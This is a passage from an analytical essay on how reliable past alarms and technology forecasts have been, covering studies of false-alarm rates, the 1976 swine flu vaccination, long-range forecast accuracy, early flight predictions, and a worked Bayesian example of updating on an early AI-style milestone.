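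Correcting a forecast twice for the known tendency to underestimate AI can produce impossible predictions. In 2021 the Hypermind forecasters predicted that scores on the MATH benchmark would rise by 5.8 percentage points, and they rose by 43.4, more than seven times as much. Steinhardt's forecast the next year implied a further gain of at least 19 points. Multiplying that gain by seven would have given a predicted score above 180%, when the maximum is 100%.

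Prediction markets can also overshoot. In the week after the Riemann proof, one market's implied probability that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thought the old price had been too low but called the new one an overreaction.

The fairest way to decide how much to adjust a group's forecast is to look at its latest record on the same kind of question. By that standard, test-score forecasts from the 421 forecasters of 2025 need little adjustment, though their revenue forecasts were far too low. The LEAP experts' test forecasts still seem to need some adjustment toward faster progress. Neither group's record shows how to adjust forecasts of when AI will take over whole occupations, because none of their forecasts on that question has reached its target date.

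## How often past alarms proved right

The AI forecasts in the last section were mostly about when machines will gain new abilities. The argument from past surprise also assumes that a new ability will be dangerous, and people often look to older alarms about chemicals, diseases and industry for evidence of this. Two groups of researchers have counted how such alarms turned out, with almost opposite results. One examined 88 supposed false alarms and accepted only four as false, while the other examined 26 alarms about environmental catastrophe and judged that none had been correct.

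### Two lists of alarms

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner tested the common complaint that the *precautionary principle* leads to rules against dangers that do not exist. Under this principle, governments should act against a suspected danger before science has proved it. Hansen and Tickner gave a fuller account in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), written for the EU's European Environment Agency.

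Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011) presented another count of past alarms to a committee of the US Congress in *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*. They looked at similar alarms to predict the outcome of the alarm over climate change. According to *The Global Warming Alarm* (Green, 2011), they collected 71 suggestions for similar alarms and kept 26.

| | Hansen and Tickner | Armstrong and colleagues |
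|---|---|---|
| Where the cases came from | Books, articles and experts alleging needless regulation | Literature searches, experts and public appeals |
| What got a case onto the list | Someone had called it a false alarm | A forecast of catastrophe caused by human activity, backed by experts, politicians and the media, with calls for strong action |
| What counted as false | Regulators acted, and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk was absent | Two of the authors judged that the harm was minor or absent, or that the truth was the opposite of the forecast |
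| Result | 4 of 88 false | 26 of 26 wrong |

Five alarms appear on both lists with opposite verdicts: acid rain, ozone damage from chemicals called CFCs, radon gas in homes, mercury in fish, and second-hand smoke. Hansen and Tickner class all five as real risks.

A 1996 US government assessment of acid rain found no known harm to most forests, but it did find damage to some sensitive ones, especially mountain spruce and fir in the eastern United States. Hansen and Tickner therefore counted the risk as real. Someone who had expected widespread damage could read the same assessment and fairly call the alarm exaggerated. Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm leaves out most cases like this, in which the danger was real but far smaller than people feared.

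### Four out of 88

Hansen and Tickner accepted these four false alarms:

- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 it required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, because saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists now generally agree that it does not have this effect in people.
- From the late 1960s, American regulators approved no new uses of radiation to kill germs in food for about twenty years by one account, though they began to allow some in the early 1980s. Expert reviews found the food safe to eat.
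- In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a fungus, Southern corn leaf blight, to ruin the harvest as it had the year before. The blight returned but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

Hansen and Tickner classified 28 of the other 84 cases as real risks and 32 as undecided. In 11 cases, no government had acted on the alarm. In seven, the critics had considered only part of the risk, for example by judging nuclear power without considering its waste. The last six were trade-offs, where removing one risk would create another. For example, nitrites in cured meat can form substances that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning.

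The share of false alarms depends heavily on which of these cases one counts.

| Cases counted | False alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 4 of 88 | 5% |
| Without the undecided and unregulated cases | 4 of 45 | 9% |
| Only those classed as real or false | 4 of 32 | 13% |
| All regulated cases, if every undecided one proved false | 36 of 77 | 47% |

The 9% figure is the fairest of these, since an undecided case is not evidence for either side. The last row is an extreme, but it shows how much the rate depends on the 32 undecided cases. Hansen and Tickner required high confidence that a risk was absent, which scientists can rarely show. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, for example, had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans.

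Leaving out alarms that did not lead to regulation makes sense for a study of regulation, but it excludes some alarms that did harm. In 1998 a small study suggested that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella might cause autism. Large studies found no link and health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, but many British parents stopped having their children vaccinated. Because no government restricted the vaccine, the case does not count as a false alarm under this rule.

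Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that the 28 "real" risks are doubtful too. He says that Hansen and colleagues counted a risk as real even when a statistical link might not have been causal, or when regulators had only assumed, to be safe, that children were eating contaminated soil, so their criteria could class a non-existent risk as real. If half of the 28 were in fact false alarms, the share of false alarms would rise from 4 of 45 to 18 of 45, or 40%. Hansen and Tickner concede that their sorting was partly subjective, but they are confident that false alarms are few.

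Even if every case were sorted correctly, the 9% would not show how often precautions prove unnecessary. The 88 cases are claims that a precaution was unnecessary, mostly from a few books by critics of regulation, and the 9% is the share of settled claims that proved correct. Nobody checked the many precautions that no critic had complained about. If the critics picked the worst examples, the rate of false alarms among all precautions is probably lower than 9%.

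Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with warnings that people ignored, and that fear of them should not stop governments from taking warranted precautions. They had no fair count of ignored warnings. The European Environment Agency's two volumes, which include their chapter, collect cases in which governments acted late. According to the agency's *More or less precaution?*, only five of the 34 case studies describe precautionary action. For the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received none they thought suitable.

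False alarms may also be rare because governments wait for strong evidence before acting. Hansen and Tickner suggest that regulators already work hard to avoid needless rules, and that courts and cost-benefit tests slow them down. If so, governments that acted earlier, on weaker evidence, should expect more false alarms.

### Twenty-six out of 26

Armstrong and colleagues' list has worse problems. It includes the warnings that asbestos causes lung disease and that lead in petrol damages the brain. Both dangers are established, and the European Environment Agency includes both substances among those "now widely known to be hazardous", so a count that treats both warnings as entirely false must be wrong.

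In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, checked the two cases he knew best. One was radon, which he had researched and which most experts believe causes several thousand cancers a year in the United States. Green and Armstrong had scored the radon forecast −1, meaning that the truth was the opposite of the forecast. Taken literally, that would mean radon in homes saves lives. They also scored the fear that electrical wiring causes cancer −1, but Gelman thought the score should have been 0, for no effect.

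Gelman also doubted that the cases were comparable, because radon and power lines could harm only a limited number of people, whereas predictions about climate change include flooded countries and ruined cities. One of his readers pointed out that none of the 26 forecasts had received a +1, the score for an accurate forecast. Another noted that only one of the four values on the scale for the results of government policy was favourable.

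Armstrong and colleagues had asked for alarms about "serious harm that could only be averted at great cost". This wording may also have skewed the list toward false alarms, because people tend to remember a warning that came true as a discovery or a disaster rather than an *alarm*. The three criteria do not exclude true warnings, but neither the search nor the scoring was blind to the expected result. The researchers were arguing that fear of climate change was a political movement and that Congress should stop funding climate research. They called the findings preliminary and invited other people to score the cases.

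### Eighteen true and 13 false

Allan Mazur, a sociologist and engineer at Syracuse University, took 31 health warnings from Edward Lawless's 1977 collection of public controversies about technology from 1948 to 1971. He judged them again a generation later, when the science was clearer, and found 18 valid and 13 mistaken, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book of the same name. That is a false-alarm rate of 42%.

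This is the most useful of the three counts because Lawless chose cases for being controversial, before anyone knew how many of the alarms would prove right. It still has a selection effect, because, as a reviewer for the library journal *Choice* pointed out, nobody has made a comparable study of warnings that the public ignored and that later proved true. The figure also depends on who is judging. Hansen and Tickner list mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate among the alleged false alarms from Mazur's book, but class both as real risks.

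Mazur also looked for signs that people could have used at the time to judge which warnings to believe. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or campaigners. A warning was also more likely to be true if it appeared when the news was not already full of other health scares. The amount of publicity was unrelated to whether a warning was true. One famous exception to these patterns is Rachel Carson's 1962 book *Silent Spring*, which warned about the pesticide DDT. Carson wrote it as a journalist and citizen, when the public was already worried about other chemicals.

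### Swine flu, 1976

Two of the four false alarms that Hansen and Tickner accepted came from people trying to avoid a repeat of an earlier disaster. The corn planters were reacting to the previous year's blight. The swine flu campaign, which caused deaths, was a reaction to the 1918 pandemic.

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died after a forced march. They had caught a new strain of influenza that resembled the virus of 1918 and 1919, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. Health officials also remembered two more recent epidemics. In 1957 the flu arrived earlier than expected, and Americans had received only about a quarter of the vaccine doses before it spread widely. That epidemic killed about 70,000 people. In 1968 officials realised too late that the strain had changed and that their vaccine no longer worked, and about 33,000 people died.

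Several theories suggested that another major flu epidemic was about to begin. One was that major epidemics came every eleven years, because the last three had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968. Three epidemics give only two intervals, which is very little evidence for a cycle. Another theory was that dangerous strains returned after sixty or seventy years, which pointed to the 1918 virus. Officials also believed that every new strain had caused a major epidemic, but they had seen only a handful of new strains.

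In March a committee advising the Center for Disease Control recommended making enough vaccine for everyone. One member suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The agency's director and a few others discussed this during a break and rejected it, because distributing the vaccine would take so long that many people would fall ill first. This was a reasonable argument, but the committee never properly debated the proposal. President Gerald Ford said he would rather be "ahead of the curve than behind it", and Congress provided $135 million.

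Before the injections began, there was some evidence that the virus was less dangerous than feared. British researchers gave it to six volunteers, and only four developed even minor symptoms. A study on monkeys suggested that it would cause a mild illness. The director later said that officials had reconsidered the programme three times, but it continued.

About 40 million of the 200 million Americans had been vaccinated when the government suspended the swine flu programme in December. By then, doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, and six of these patients had died. The disease affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. At that rate, 40 million vaccinated people would have had 200 to 400 cases, so the December count was probably incomplete. The government spent more than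 $100 million on the programme and about as much again on the lawsuits that followed. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere that winter.

Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was clearly wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. That seems fair about making the vaccine, but injecting it before the virus had spread is harder to defend. Officials could have stored it and kept watching for an outbreak, wasting money but harming nobody. The memory of 1957 made them think mainly about being late and gave them little reason to ask how likely this epidemic was.

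### Harms that people prevented

A count of the alarms that proved right can also be too low, because people act on some alarms. Armstrong and colleagues found that governments had intervened in 23 of their 26 cases. If an intervention works, the harm stays small, and someone scoring the forecast years later may conclude that it was wrong.

If 50 of 100 warnings are sound and governments prevent 40 of the disasters they predict, only ten of those disasters happen. Anyone who counts disasters will then think that 10% of the warnings were right, when the true figure is 50%.

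Damage to the ozone layer, which shields life from the sun's ultraviolet rays, is the clearest case of a harm that people limited by acting. Several countries banned CFCs because of the 1976 report that Grace cites, and Johnson & Johnson stopped using them in its aerosols in 1977, eight years before researchers discovered the ozone hole. Manufacturers have since replaced them. Scientists could measure the ozone and knew the chemistry, so they had good evidence of the danger without waiting for large numbers of skin cancers.

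The year 2000 computer bug is harder to judge. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900, and people feared failures in banks, power grids and other systems. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. That could mean that the repairs worked or that the danger was small. Organisations that made no repairs would provide a better test. By some accounts, many small businesses did nothing and still had few problems, which suggests that the fears were exaggerated. But some of them may have been using standard software that the makers had already fixed.

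In general, the absence of a disaster is strong evidence of a false alarm only if nobody acted, or if some people did not act and fared just as well. The swine flu programme meets the second condition, because 160 million Americans went unvaccinated and there was still no epidemic.

### Attempts to act a decade ahead

Most of these alarms concerned dangers that people thought were already present or only a year or two away. AI Impacts looked for cases that more closely resembled preparing for advanced AI, in which someone acted at least a decade ahead against a new and severe threat, with little chance to learn from mistakes along the way. In 2020 a researcher there spent about half an hour on each of 20 cases and rated them from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. The weighting gave 30 of its 44 points to how far ahead people acted and how little feedback they received.

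The average score was 5.6. The table shows a selection, with Leo Szilard's warnings about the atomic bomb and the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering for comparison.

| Case | Score | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard | 7.24 | Comparison case |
| Antibiotic resistance | 7.11 | Doctors could learn from experience throughout |
| Nordic Gene Bank (a store of seeds) | 6.74 | The danger could have come at any time |
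| *The Population Bomb* | 5.99 | The forecasts failed, and action came only 5 to 10 years ahead |
| Year 2000 computer bug | 5.76 | Easy to fix, even late |
| Asilomar | 5.70 | Comparison case; the danger could have come at any time |
| Missile gap | 3.22 | People thought the danger was already present |

The scores measure how closely a case resembles early action under great uncertainty, not whether the action was wise. *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 book by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, scored above Asilomar even though it wrongly predicted mass starvation in the 1970s.

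AI Impacts found no clear example, though it thought six cases deserved more research. The most promising was antibiotic resistance. In his 1945 Nobel lecture, Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned that people who took too little of it might breed resistant microbes. But even in this case, people could see what was happening and adjust. The researcher also found feedback in other cases where they had not expected it. Planners preparing for Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes, and the Swiss, who prepared mountain defences against invasion, could watch other countries' wars.

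AI Impacts suggests two explanations. Feedback may be common, in which case people preparing for advanced AI should expect some too, or AI may be a rare exception. The survey's ratings were too rough to show which is right, and more than half the cases had an upper estimate above Szilard's score. The survey does show how little evidence there is about acting decades ahead. The few examples are doubtful and several have unknown outcomes, so a reliable success rate can't be calculated from them.

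### Past prophecies of doom

Some critics answer the argument from past surprise by saying that people have often predicted that a technology would bring disaster, that these predictions have always been wrong, and that the latest one will be too.

Ben Landau-Taylor's essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) traces popular fears that technology will end civilisation to the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin said that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Bombers did destroy cities, but civilisation survived, and Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their pre-war populations within about a decade. Later predictions were about radiation, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming.

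Landau-Taylor sees a pattern in these cases. Scholars first show that something could destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some then give vivid accounts, based on weaker arguments, of how it might happen within a decade or two. Activists and film-makers drop the caveats, and the public believes the story for twenty or thirty years before losing interest. He thinks the same thing is now happening with AI. He notes that Yudkowsky gives no dates, and that careful authors who speak only of possible scenarios are never publicly proved wrong.

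His essay shows that a doomsday story can become popular whether or not it is true, so popularity is weak evidence. It does not show that the stories are false, and he accepts that each must be judged on its technical merits. He counts pollution among the failed prophecies, but he also describes how wealthy countries required factories to clean up in the 1970s, so the harm was at least partly prevented. On global warming and nuclear winter (the idea that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests), he gives his own view of questions that are still open.

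Humanity's past survival is also poor evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction that humanity would die out. Smaller disasters such as famines and epidemics don't have this problem, since survivors can count which predictions proved right and which proved wrong.

In everyday arguments, people who dismiss a warning often cite only one past false alarm. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has compared fears about AI with old fears about coffee. Scott Alexander replied in 2024 that one mistaken worry shows only that people sometimes worry needlessly, which everyone already knew. People also worried too little about tobacco and about lead in petrol. To draw a lesson from such cases, critics would have to show that needless worry is more common than neglected danger.

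Alexander added that a past worry picked at random would be slight evidence about the next one, but an example that someone went looking for is evidence of almost nothing. He admitted that his own side also goes looking for examples when it cites Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy. That story refutes only the few people who are completely certain that a technology is impossible.

*the doomers were right*, an essay from 2025, argues that many of the mocked warnings were partly correct. Coffee houses did breed revolution, as rulers had feared. Machines put textile workers out of work, and books made people worse at memorising poems. The essay accepts that these changes were worth it overall, and some of its other examples are disputable, such as the claim that television destroyed people's ability to read complex works. Still, its examples show that a warning can be right about what a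 technology will change but wrong about whether the result will be ruinous, so people can honestly disagree about whether it proved right, as they did with acid rain.

Alexander doubted that anyone could fully compare needless worry with neglected danger. For public health warnings, Mazur's count of 18 true warnings and 13 false ones comes closest, but the two numbers are too similar to help anyone decide whether to believe the next warning.

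## How often technologies arrive earlier than forecast

A warning can be right about a danger without showing when it will arrive. The argument that past surprises justify haste depends on technologies having arrived earlier than forecast more often than later. A few researchers have partly tested this by scoring every prediction on old lists, including the forgotten ones. Their results give little support to the idea that technologies usually arrive earlier than forecast.

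### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, checked the list by asking eight experienced technologists to grade each item on a five-point scale. He counted an item as correct if its average grade was in the top two.

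According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016), about 45 of the 100 forecasts were correct. The best included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst included human hibernation for months at a time and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with at most about half in any other field. Albright thinks computing was easier to predict because in 1967 its costs were already falling steadily and its capabilities were rising.

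Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Even on a milder reading that Muehlhauser considers, in which they gave each item only a 65 to 90% chance, they expected too much. The economist John Kay similarly argues in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that anyone who in 1966 had projected past progress in materials, transport and medicines into the future would have expected far more than happened, with electronics the one large exception.

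Kahn and Wiener listed only things they thought would happen, so Albright's grading of their list can reveal technologies that failed to appear, but not ones that appeared when nobody expected them.

### Why the scores differ so much

Military forecasters seem to have done far better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about weapons and equipment for ground warfare in 2020. The forecasts came from five sources, one of them a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged them and gave an average score of 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about sensors, communications and other information technology averaged 0.87, and those about physical things like guns, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

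The score is high partly because of how the forecasts were judged. A forecast counted as true if anyone in any developed country had a tested system, an experimental version in use or a product on sale by 2020. The technology did not have to be common, and it could have arrived at any time before the deadline. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research succeeds" became a plain prediction. They held senior posts at the Army Research Laboratory, which plans decades ahead, and they argue that such forecasts are useful for planning. They did not count important technologies that the forecasters had missed, which they call a profound limitation.

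Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, used a stricter test. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned her to check predictions made at least ten years ahead in government, industry and research reports. She counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. For example, a 1990 prediction for 2000 was correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 47 of the 128 technology forecasts were correct.

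The two tests differ greatly. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that the army would have a certain guided shell in 2020, and the shell went on sale in 2005. Kott and Perconti would score the forecast as correct, but Mullins would score it as wrong because the shell came more than seven years early.

| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | Correct | Does early arrival count as an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
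| Albright | 100 innovations listed in 1967 | 33 | about 45% | No |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, forecast in the 1990s | 20 to 30 | 76% | No |
| Mullins | 128 technology forecasts | 10 or more | 37% | Yes, if it is early enough |

These percentages are weak evidence of skill unless we know how hard the forecasts were. Mullins estimated that random guesses would be correct 21% of the time. Her test showed only that no forecasting method was clearly worse than guessing, though she concluded that every method beat it. Forecasts based on expert judgement were correct 17% of the time, compared with 49% for forecasts that extended a measured trend.

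Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study for Open Philanthropy, wrote in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he did not find the guessing baseline convincing. He also noted that long-range forecasters rarely say how confident they are. Few of the misses in these studies therefore count as surprises in the strict sense.

### Early, late and never

Mullins also measured the number of years between each event and its forecast date, and found that events were as likely to come early as late. Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, had found the same in an earlier set of technology forecasts. On this evidence alone, a planner would have no reason to shift a typical forecast earlier or later.

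Mullins could measure the gap between forecast and actual dates only for events that had happened. After she set aside 12 extreme misses, 423 forecasts remained, of which 236 had come true and 187 had not. If about half of the 236 came true early, then roughly 118 of the 423 events, or 28%, happened earlier than forecast, some by only a year or two. The forecasts cover population and economics as well as technology, so 28% is a rough guide to the share of technologies that arrive early. It still suggests that early arrival is common, but less common than arriving late or never.

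Mullins analysed 58 forecasts based on expert judgement, nearly all from a 1964 RAND study. Half a century later, 39 had not come true. The other 19 had, on average about six years ahead of the forecast date, so looking only at those would give the misleading impression that experts underestimate how fast technology moves.

Part of this early bias would appear even if the experts' forecasts were unbiased. Suppose experts predict that five inventions will arrive in year 20, and they arrive in years 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. The errors average to zero. But in year 22 the last two haven't arrived yet, so a study done then would count only the first three, which came five years early on average.

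Some of the extreme cases of early arrival were not real. Of the 12 misses that Mullins set aside, five concerned technology, and three of those appeared to have arrived 27 to 42 years early only because the events had happened before the forecast was written. In 1964, for example, experts predicted a light rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. Mullins's researchers suspected that they had misunderstood such forecasts.

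### Predictions of human-level AI

Until a technology exists, the only forecasts of its arrival that can be proven wrong are those that gave a date that has already passed, and so were too early. A forecast can be shown to be too late only once the technology arrives.

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), the best-known study of AI predictions, analysed 95 predictions of when people would create human-level AI. (This is Stuart Armstrong, not the Armstrong who counted environmental alarms.) The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts contradicted each other, and that their predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had failed. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so the failed predictions could only have been too early.

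Armstrong and Sotala (2012) made an error when they compared AI researchers' forecasts with those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their study therefore does not show that AI researchers know no more than anyone else about when AI will arrive.

Collections of public predictions also over-represent people who expect AI soon, because few people bother to announce that nothing will happen for a long time. The discussion guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* compares surveys of groups such as AI researchers with public statements by similar people, and the surveys gave dates up to 23 years later. The guide calls the comparison very cursory, but later dates in surveys make sense, since surveys include people who would not otherwise have stated a view.

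Schnaars and Carvalho (2004), in *Predicting the market evolution of computers*, reviewed predictions about computers published between the mid-1940s and 1964. They concluded that experts' failure to foresee how computers would change people's lives was limited to the years before 1950, when very few machines existed. This contradicts the common claim that nobody foresaw how important computers would become.

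### Sudden jumps

A forecaster who extends a steady trend will predict a technology's arrival too late if progress suddenly leaps ahead. In 2020 AI Impacts published a search for such leaps in 37 technological trends, including the height of buildings, the size of ships and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The researchers measured each leap by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equalled.

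They found ten events that were clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress:

- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, for the height of structures
- the steamship *Great Eastern* (1858), for the size of ships
- the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic (1858 and 1866), for the speed of sending a message
- the Paris Gun (1918), a German weapon whose shells flew higher than any earlier man-made object
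- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic (1919), for the speed of crossing it
- the George Washington Bridge (1931), for the length of a bridge span
- the atomic bomb (1945), for explosive power per kilogram
- the ICBM (1958), for the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic
- a material discovered in 1987 that conducts electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier ones

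About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. The researchers had chosen many of the trends because they suspected a jump, so the share among all technologies is probably lower.

A jump in a trend can also be predictable. The *Great Eastern* took about four years to build beside the Thames in London, and the engineers of the George Washington Bridge knew how long its span would be before work began. Anyone who followed those projects could have predicted the records years ahead, though not from the trend alone. The atomic bomb surprised the public but not the thousands of people who knew what they were making. The 1987 material was a better example of a surprise, because scientists could not have learned its properties from a building plan.

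### Fifty years, a thousand years, ten million years

Advocates of early action often prefer single stories to lists of examples, and the most popular stories are about the history of flight. Writers disagree about whether Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that flight was fifty or a thousand years away.

In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, Wilbur Wright said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and that he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. Fred Kelly's authorised biography of the brothers, published in 1943, gives the figure as a thousand years, based on Orville's memory. In another account, Wilbur recalled saying that people would fly, but not in the brothers' lifetime. All three are recollections from after the brothers had flown, and at most one can be exact.

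Wilbur was a relevant expert, which makes his remark better evidence than most. But he made it on the way home from a disappointing season, when the brothers' new glider had produced much less lift than they had calculated. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, tested wing shapes and got better figures. Their 1902 glider flew well, and by the end of that year they were looking for an engine. Wilbur therefore held that gloomy forecast for a few months at most, and he would have given a quite different one in December 1902.

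The *New York Times* prediction has a clearer source but a less relevant author. On 9 October 1903 the newspaper published an editorial titled "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". Two days earlier, a piloted aircraft designed by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had fallen into the Potomac River on launch. Reasoning from how long birds took to evolve wings, the writer suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might build a working flying machine in "one million to ten million years". The Wright brothers made their first powered flight 69 days after the editorial appeared.

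The editorial was a joke at Langley's expense, written by someone who did not build aircraft. Langley had flown unpiloted steam-powered models for more than half a mile in 1896, and the War Department had given him $50,000 to build a full-sized machine. He expected to succeed in 1903, and the Wrights were already in North Carolina preparing their own machine. The people closest to the problem did not think flight would take a million years, so the editorial shows only that a newspaper writer could be badly wrong.

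Choosing the right experts may not be enough, however. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular field. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

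### Fusion and the missing failures

Nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, is the usual counterexample to flight. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that within two decades people would learn to control the release of fusion energy, which weapon designers had already released in a hydrogen bomb. In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fuel capsule than its lasers had delivered to it, though far less than the lasers had drawn from the grid. More than seventy years after Bhabha's prediction, no fusion power station supplies electricity.

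Bhabha was as relevant an expert as Wilbur Wright, but he erred in the opposite direction. Similarly, American analysts expected a Soviet atomic bomb nearly four years later than it came, while Herbert Simon and Allen Newell expected a computer chess champion about thirty years too early. Pairs like these show that both errors happen, but not which is more common, because whoever makes the list decides how many of each to include.

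People also remember mistaken sceptics better than mistaken optimists. Many readers know the *New York Times* editorial, but few have heard of Hiram Maxim, a wealthy inventor who built a giant steam-powered flying machine in the 1890s, crashed it during a test and gave up. Someone who collects examples of mistaken sceptics usually starts with a famous invention and looks for people who doubted it, which leaves out failures like Maxim's.

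Looking only at technologies that arrived can make sceptics seem less reliable than enthusiasts, even when the reverse is true. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten prominent people comment on each of twenty possible technologies, and that five are always sceptical and five always enthusiastic. Five of the technologies arrive. A writer who studies only those five will find 25 wrong predictions by sceptics and none by enthusiasts. The writer will miss the 75 wrong predictions by enthusiasts about the fifteen technologies that failed.

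Carl Shulman's 2013 warning about famous examples of early action also applies to lists of mistaken sceptics, because a success rate means almost nothing when people remember cases for their outcomes. Muehlhauser found the same kind of selection when he looked into long-range forecasting. Most of the arguments he had seen about whether it is possible relied only on hand-picked examples, with supporters citing a few forecasts that look prescient and sceptics citing a few that failed.

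### Reading old forecasts with hindsight

Knowing the outcome also changes how people read a vague forecast. In 1964, experts predicted that a central store of data "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Readers today think of the internet, but Muehlhauser points out that the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. The technology can therefore be counted as early, on time or late. The judges in Kott and Perconti's study had similar trouble because they often had to guess which features a forecaster had in mind.

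People in a position to know were often less surprised than everyone else. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal review based on impressions rather than a count, suggests that educated opinion at any time greatly underestimates what will become feasible, while professional futurists judge this better but often expect it too soon. This partly agrees with Fye et al., who found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

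If that is right, whether a forecast is too early or too late depends on who made it. It would be reasonable to move up the dates that newspapers and the general public expect, but doing the same to an enthusiast's date would usually make it less accurate. Forecasts of AI test scores since 2021 are a partial exception, because skilled forecasters also expected many of those results later than they came.

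## From a past surprise to a decision

Old forecasts give a planner a rough idea of how often technologies arrive earlier than predicted. To apply one early arrival to a precaution she is considering, she must revise the chance that the danger will arrive soon, then decide whether the new figure justifies the cost of preparing. The example below shows both steps with invented numbers.

### One early milestone

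The planner is worried about a dangerous technology that nobody has built yet. She thinks there is an 80% chance that progress in the field is slow and a 20% chance that it is fast. The technology has a 2% chance of arriving in any given year if progress is slow, and a 15% chance if it is fast.

She calculates the chance of arrival within five years as one minus the chance that it arrives in none of them. That gives 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup> = 9.6% if progress is slow and 1 − 0.85<sup>5</sup> = 55.6% if it is fast. Weighted by her confidence in each theory, the overall chance is 0.8 × 9.6% + 0.2 × 55.6%, or about 19%.

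Engineers then reach a lesser milestone in the same field ahead of schedule. She had given this a 10% chance if progress was slow and a 50% chance if it was fast. Using Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities, she multiplies her confidence in each theory by the chance of the milestone under that theory. The results are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for slow progress and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for fast progress. The probability of fast progress therefore rises from 20% to 0.10 / 0.18, or about 56%. The chance of arrival within five years becomes 0.44 × 9.6% + 0.56 × 55.6%, or about 35%.

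The early milestone changed her estimate this much because it was five times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress. How much it surprised her is irrelevant. A feat with a 1% chance under slow progress and a 1.2% chance under fast progress would surprise her far more, but it would raise her probability of fast progress only from 20% to 23%.

She also has to learn from milestones that don't come early. This one had an 82% chance of not coming early, and in that case the probability of fast progress would have fallen to 12% and the chance of arrival within five years to 15%. Someone who shortens her forecast after every surprise, but leaves it alone when nothing happens, will end up expecting everything soon, regardless of how fast progress really is.

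### When the new odds change the decision

A simple rule for the planner is to act if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

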